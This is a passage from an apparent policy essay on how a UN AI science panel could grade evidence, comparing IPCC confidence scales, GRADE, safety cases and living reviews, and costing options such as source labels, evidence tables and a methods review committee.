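| Living review | The doubling time is four to seven months, as of 1 July 2026. The next search is on 1 August, and a new estimate outside this range will trigger a revision. |

The IPCC version separates what researchers have measured from what they expect, while the published wording joins the two with an "if". It rates the evidence only "medium" because one organisation, METR, made most of the measurements. The safety case covers a single agent, and its 68% comes from multiplying the probabilities of three judgments: that the agent fails month-long tasks in tests (95%), that the testers drew out its full ability (80%), and that a harmful project is no easier than the test tasks (90%). The safety case needs an early review date because, at the published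 pace, agents could handle tasks three to eight times as long within a year. The living review would already have needed revising, since by November the estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months.

The IPCC's scales are the most practical of the four for a summary that covers many subjects. Forecasts would be a useful addition for trends, and safety cases better suit regulators deciding on a single product.

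### Designs between full GRADE and none

The easiest option is to label sources. The assessment would state beside each reference who produced the data, whether that organisation had an interest in the result, and whether outsiders could check it. At five minutes each, labelling the 386 references in the UN panel's July report would take about four working days. The likely problem is that readers would treat the label as a verdict on the source's quality. They might dismiss Mozilla's count of the bugs it has fixed because a company produced it, and trust a poor preprint because it came from a university.

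It would be more useful to publish an evidence table for only the most important claims. Each row would give the exact claim, the studies behind it, their main weaknesses, a rating, and what finding would change the rating. Raters could use GRADE for effects of use and present capabilities, and the IPCC's scales for trends and unprecedented harms. Suppose an assessment has 20 key claims, and each takes two raters two days, plus one person-day to settle their differences. That comes to 100 person-days, or four weeks for a team of five. This would be feasible for an annual report and would cover the claims that ministers are most likely to repeat.

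The tables could fail if writers leave out claims they know will get embarrassing ratings, as some IPCC authors do. The assessment could make this harder by including in the tables every factual claim from its summary, and by fixing the list of claims before anyone rates the evidence.

The strongest design adds a small methods committee that can send a draft back. If five people from outside the assessment each worked for two weeks, the review would take 50 working days of labour per report. The delay may matter more than the labour, because even the one to two months typical at WHO would take up a large part of a yearly cycle. To limit the delay, the assessors could give the committee two weeks to respond, then publish with any objections attached. The committee should be able to object to missing searches or unexplained ratings, but not to conclusions.

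Such a committee could be bypassed, as WHO's sometimes has been when departments gave their guidelines another name. The UN panel could do this with its thematic briefs, which Oweke says get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The committee would therefore have to check the briefs too, perhaps within a few days. Appointing the committee would also be contentious. When governments negotiated the panel's creation, developing countries wanted some government guidance of its work, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. If governments chose the committee's members, they could regain that influence through disputes over method, as Saudi Arabia's delegates tried to do at the IPCC. If the panel chose them, critics could fairly question the committee's independence. It might be safer for national science academies to choose them, although some academies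 depend on government money.
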